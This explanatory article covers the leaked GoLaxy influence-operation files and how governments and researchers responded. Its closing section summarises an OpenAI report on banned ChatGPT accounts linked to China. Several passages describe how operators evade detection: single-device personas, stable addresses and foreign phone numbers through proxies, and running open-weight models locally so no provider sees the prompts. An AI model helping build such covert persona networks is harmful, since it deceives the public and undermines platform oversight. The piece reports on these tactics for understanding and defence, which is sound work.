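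The lack of evidence has a practical cause. According to Defense One, officials had previously said that US intelligence could not assess the effect of foreign campaigns in 2024 because analysts would have had to comb through Americans' own posts, compromising free speech rights. Ohlberg suggests that results may be modest because Chinese companies designed these systems for use in China, where officials can delete criticism as well as answer it. They cannot delete it on foreign platforms.

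### What GoLaxy denies

GoLaxy told the Times that it was not creating a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, and told Goldstein and Benson that its business was commercial intelligence. The evidence against these statements includes the four accounts, the laboratory's claim to several hundred more, and a set of slides advertising an account-farming system for twelve foreign platforms. The slides list possible uses for an account, including influence, advertising and a "water army", Chinese slang for paid posters. Doublethink Lab also found instructions for avoiding detection with international phone numbers and proxy internet addresses, according to The Online Citizen. GoLaxy could reply that the bots belonged to the laboratory, and the text of the slides doesn't name the firm that made them. That defence would not explain why GoLaxy's own engineers were connected to fake accounts.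 The denial of psychological profiling is harder to refute, because the profile templates in the readable files have no fields for personality.

GoLaxy's least credible statement is its denial of any work on Hong Kong or on elections. The Taiwan weekly report is entirely about an election, and both it and the specification with the US election template carry GoLaxy's full name. GoLaxy also denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but its speaker in the GoPro script used the same phrase, "technical support", to describe what departments had received. The speaker may have been exaggerating to impress the visiting leaders. Unless the files are forgeries, though, GoLaxy at least produced election analysis and offered it to someone.

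GoLaxy worded its statement about Americans more carefully. It said that its products were "mainly based on open-source data" and that it was not "specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". This could be true of a firm that gathers public information on thousands of people, including some members of Congress. It is harder to reconcile with a list of members of Congress, or with a system whose designers used Donald Trump's name in a sample profile and planned a page on each presidential candidate. The claim about open-source data is consistent with the 23 million Taiwanese household records only if "mainly" allows for a very large exception.

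## How did governments, researchers and AI companies respond?

The GoLaxy leak led to warnings, proposals and a few official statements, but no known penalty for the company. Two members of Congress cited GoLaxy in a letter to the US intelligence chief in September 2025. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, reportedly named the company in a January 2026 report. As of December 2026, no sanction, Entity List decision or bill naming GoLaxy was publicly known in the US or Taiwan. Other actions on foreign influence in the same period, including deep cuts to the US offices that tracked it, had separate causes.

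### What the Vanderbilt researchers asked for

In their Salt Lake Tribune essay, Goldstein and Benson asked academics to map how hostile states combine AI, open-source intelligence and online influence campaigns. They wanted the Defense Department to target foreign influence networks, and the FBI to work closely with platforms to find and counter false personas. They also called on companies to get better at detecting AI-generated content.

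Detecting AI text would have caught only part of GoPro's output as the 2020 scripts describe it, because the software helped people write posts and its bots also reposted other people's material. Account behaviour is often a better clue. Doublethink Lab traced two of its four GoLaxy accounts through their links to company engineers, a method that works whether a person or an AI wrote the posts. Platforms also look for coordination, and Ohlberg writes that this has pushed GoLaxy away from bulk automation and towards imitating ordinary users. Each persona posts from one device with a stable internet address and keeps to one time zone, which makes the accounts harder to link but more expensive to run.

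Benson told Vanderbilt University that universities were well placed to lead this research because they are independent of commercial and political agendas. The claim is a little awkward for an institute headed by Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency. Still, Vanderbilt published the archive, which allowed others to check its researchers' interpretation, and both Doublethink Lab and Ohlberg did so.

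Nakasone joined Goldstein in August 2025 to discuss the findings with reporters at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign*, he described a "next generation" phase in Chinese information operations and contrasted it with Russia's traditional methods. He recommended "persistent engagement", in which the United States constantly contends with its adversaries online. He told Defense One that spy agencies should use their existing powers to track threats overseas, and that private companies would have to take part.

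Goldstein saw little use for new regulation and preferred funding research into detection. He also thought that American operators could take down accounts and personas hidden on Chinese-aligned infrastructure, much as they dismantle the systems used to launch hacks. Such an operation could disable the servers through which fake accounts connect, but only the platforms can close the accounts, and the people behind them could rent new servers. No US operation of this kind against GoLaxy is publicly known.

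In the comments Defense One quoted, Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, praised China's system of AI governance but did not address GoLaxy.

### The US offices that warned the public

The essay's request to the FBI came at a bad time. By August 2025, The New York Times reported, the Trump administration had dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that warned the public about foreign influence campaigns, but spy agencies were still collecting intelligence on them.

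On 20 August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced more staff cuts, which together with earlier ones would shrink her office by nearly half, according to the risk-analysis firm Stratfor. The cuts included the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which combined intelligence on foreign influence from across the agencies. During the 2024 campaign, the center had briefed journalists and local officials on Russian fakes, such as videos of ballots supposedly destroyed in Pennsylvania. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* described it as the last federal body dedicated to tracking such interference.

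The administration had two main arguments. It accused the offices of censoring Americans by working with social media companies to remove false claims about the 2020 election and Covid vaccines, and it argued that they duplicated work done elsewhere. The New Republic's *Tulsi Gabbard Just Exposed U.S. to Foreign Threats With Job Cuts* quotes a fact sheet in which Gabbard's office called the center "redundant" and alleged that the Biden administration had used it to justify suppressing speech. Gabbard's office said that other units would take over the center's functions.

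Critics replied that Congress had created the center deliberately. Himes and Warner (2026), the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, called it "the product of bipartisan legislation in 2019". Their colleagues argued that splitting up its work would leave nobody responsible for coordinating a response.

The free-speech complaint is mostly about officials asking platforms to remove Americans' posts. It is a less persuasive reason to stop telling the public what foreign governments are doing, which doesn't require removing any posts. But the critics can't blame the cuts for how late the public learned about GoLaxy. American agencies had watched the company during the 2024 election, when the center was still running, but its work became widely known only after a leak.

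### Letters and hearings in Washington

On 5 September 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi and André Carson, two Democrats on the House committee on China, wrote to Gabbard about the cuts and cited the Times report on GoLaxy. Barnes reported in *U.S. is increasingly exposed to Chinese election threats, lawmakers say* that the two accused her of "stripping away the guardrails" against foreign influence. Gabbard's spokeswoman, Olivia Coleman, called the letter factually wrong and "an obvious effort to spread manufactured panic", and said the office's core functions and expertise were intact.

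The letter is the clearest official reaction to the leak in the United States, but it had no legal force. The minority-party lawmakers who signed it cited GoLaxy as a reason to keep an office open and did not propose a measure against the company.

Defense One's *Senators call for election-security briefing from intel chief* (2025) reports that two other Democrats, Mark Warner and Alex Padilla, asked for a briefing by 10 October. They feared that Gabbard had told the agencies to stop reporting on foreign threats to elections. In July 2026 House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) told the acting director that the agencies were breaking several laws on reporting to Congress. One law required an assessment of foreign threats 180 days before a federal election, and the midterms were only four months away. If the Democrats were right, the problem now affected required reports to Congress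 as well as public warnings.

Republicans also took up foreign influence in 2026, though not GoLaxy specifically. Congressman Lance Gooden asked the Justice Department to investigate state-backed propaganda and foreign-linked funding (Office of Congressman Lance Gooden, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*). A House subcommittee under Bill Huizenga scheduled a hearing on covert foreign influence for 15 September, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

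### Taiwan names the company

Taiwan's National Security Bureau published its analysis of China's "cognitive warfare" on 11 January 2026. According to California Insider's *China Employs Government-Civilian Partnership in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says*, the bureau said that Chinese bodies including the internet regulator, the Ministry of State Security and the military's Political Work Department had directed GoLaxy and Meiya Pico to collect data on Taiwanese politicians and opinion leaders. The bureau said the purpose was "targeted propaganda campaigns" against some of them.

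If "directed" means that the state gave GoLaxy instructions, the Taiwanese intelligence finding goes further than the leaked files, which identify state clients but contain no order for a specific campaign. How much the finding adds depends on whether the bureau had its own sources. A Taiwanese official who spoke about GoLaxy in September 2025 relied on the Vanderbilt research, and the bureau may have done the same.

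The bureau also counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, the Taipei Times reported. This figure covers all Chinese activity, and nobody has said what share belongs to GoLaxy. Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026) describes various technology and marketing companies that run accounts and fake news sites. In April the bureau told legislators it had identified about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages made with generative AI, and warned of interference in November's local elections, according to the Taipei Times.

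None of these reports imposes a penalty, and the closest thing to a new law is a set of draft amendments to the National Intelligence Services Act, which members of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party had proposed by early May 2026. According to the Taipei Times, the draft would define cognitive warfare as the use of AI or other means by foreign or hostile forces to spread "false or misleading information" with intent to disrupt government or society. That would cover deepfakes and invented scandals, but it less clearly covers what GoLaxy's analysts recommended in December 2023, which was to organise commenters to argue one party's side of a trade dispute. Such comments can be sincere-sounding opinions or even true, and the deception lies in hiding who arranged them. A court might decide that a hidden sponsor makes a message misleading, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

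### Sanctions and export controls

According to The Online Citizen, Doublethink Lab used the files to argue that China relies on commercial companies as well as its military and intelligence agencies for influence work, and that this creates openings for sanctions and further investigation.

Some companies linked to GoLaxy, including its shareholder Sugon, are already under US restrictions, but these measures do not list GoLaxy itself. The US added GoLaxy's partners Meiya Pico and an iFlytek subsidiary to the Entity List in October 2019, years before the leak, over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Subsidiaries of the search company Baidu also appear as partners, and in November 2025 the Pentagon indicated that it was considering Baidu for a separate list of Chinese military companies.

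An Entity List entry would require suppliers to get a licence before sending GoLaxy any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. These rules can also apply to foreign companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the list, announced on 17 June that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei and its listed affiliates. Bosch had sent them about $72 million worth of sensors and car software from outside the United States.

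GoLaxy needs much less from abroad than Huawei does. A listing might cut it off from advanced chips and some commercial software, but it could still collect public posts, buy phone numbers and proxy addresses, and use Chinese computers and language models. Financial sanctions could freeze any American assets and keep American investors and partners away, but they would hardly reduce its income, because its known customers are mostly Chinese government bodies. Those customers could also turn to one of GoLaxy's many competitors, or to the state laboratory that shares its staff and projects.

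Further investigation looks more useful, because companies leave traces that an intelligence unit would not, such as share registers, procurement notices, old web pages and engineers' careless use of social media. Researchers have already used all of these to investigate GoLaxy. But procurement records can omit a buyer's name, and companies can delete web pages, as GoLaxy did. Other companies also learn from each exposure which traces to remove.

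### Vetting research partners

Ohlberg proposes acting earlier, before research becomes a product. She argues that Western universities should consider the Chinese Academy of Sciences' work on social media manipulation when they vet Chinese partners. In her view, the United States and its allies should not support that work with money, expertise or technology.

A university that checked only for the name GoLaxy would miss most of the risk. The same team appears in the files as a company and as a laboratory of the Institute of Computing Technology, and a foreign academic would be much more likely to encounter it as the laboratory. Other institutes are involved too. Ohlberg points to the Academy's Institute of Automation, whose researchers hold shares in another public-sentiment firm, Zhongke Wenge. She also cites the Harbin Institute of Technology, whose cybersecurity school works closely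 with the company Anting on autonomous systems for intervening on social media, including X.

Vetting could stop joint laboratories, funded projects and transfers of unpublished work, but Chinese researchers could still read published papers and download open software, both of which are plentiful in text generation. The institutes are large and have many scientists who have nothing to do with propaganda, so a ban on whole institutions would end a lot of harmless research. Checking individual laboratories and people would take more work but do less damage.

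Ohlberg advises more broadly that the impact of these companies "should be neither exaggerated nor underestimated". Benson is more alarmed. He told Vanderbilt University that cost, scale and human labour had once seemed to limit propaganda, and that GoLaxy "showed those limits no longer apply". The archive fits Ohlberg's view better, at least for the years it covers, because GoPro's engineers were struggling with account farming. But an operation can do harm without changing anyone's mind. Ohlberg also warns that even crude bot networks can silence people, by flooding a discussion at a sensitive moment or reporting a critic's posts in bulk until a platform removes them.

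### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Both probably originated in China, and both used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The report does not mention GoLaxy.

The first cluster produced English comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, and fake accounts posted them on X. OpenAI judged that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, but did not name the company. That description would fit many firms in the public-sentiment industry. The second cluster made cartoons and comments attacking US tariffs and technology policy, and one user called the accounts a "water army". Its operators used vocabulary typical of China's public security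 system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

A model provider sees activity that a social media platform does not. The first group asked ChatGPT to polish its work reports, including one on how to build believable personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and avoid detection. It also asked for code to automate logins across several platforms. An investigator working from X would have seen only the finished posts.

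ChatGPT's refusals were less useful than the bans. The model declined to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. When the second group asked for a design for a system to monitor "key persons" online, the model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. It wrote the comments about electricity prices because a complaint about a power bill is harmless on its own. OpenAI could recognise the campaign only by looking at many requests together.

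Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category on a scale of how far operations spread. OpenAI still called the campaigns significant for what they reveal about Chinese intentions. It has a stake in that judgment because it depends on data centers and was itself a target. A connected network on X had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. None of the accounts making that claim appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so banning ChatGPT users would not have stopped them. X suspended the accounts it found separately.

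OpenAI cannot monitor or block the use of models that people run on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer then sees no prompts and has no account to ban. OpenAI acknowledges that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese models, and says it cannot tell why these two groups chose an American one. DeepSeek's R1, which GoLaxy advertised as part of its public platform, can be downloaded. If GoLaxy ran it on its own machines to write posts, even DeepSeek would not see the requests, and the platforms where the posts appeared would be the first outsiders with a chance to notice.
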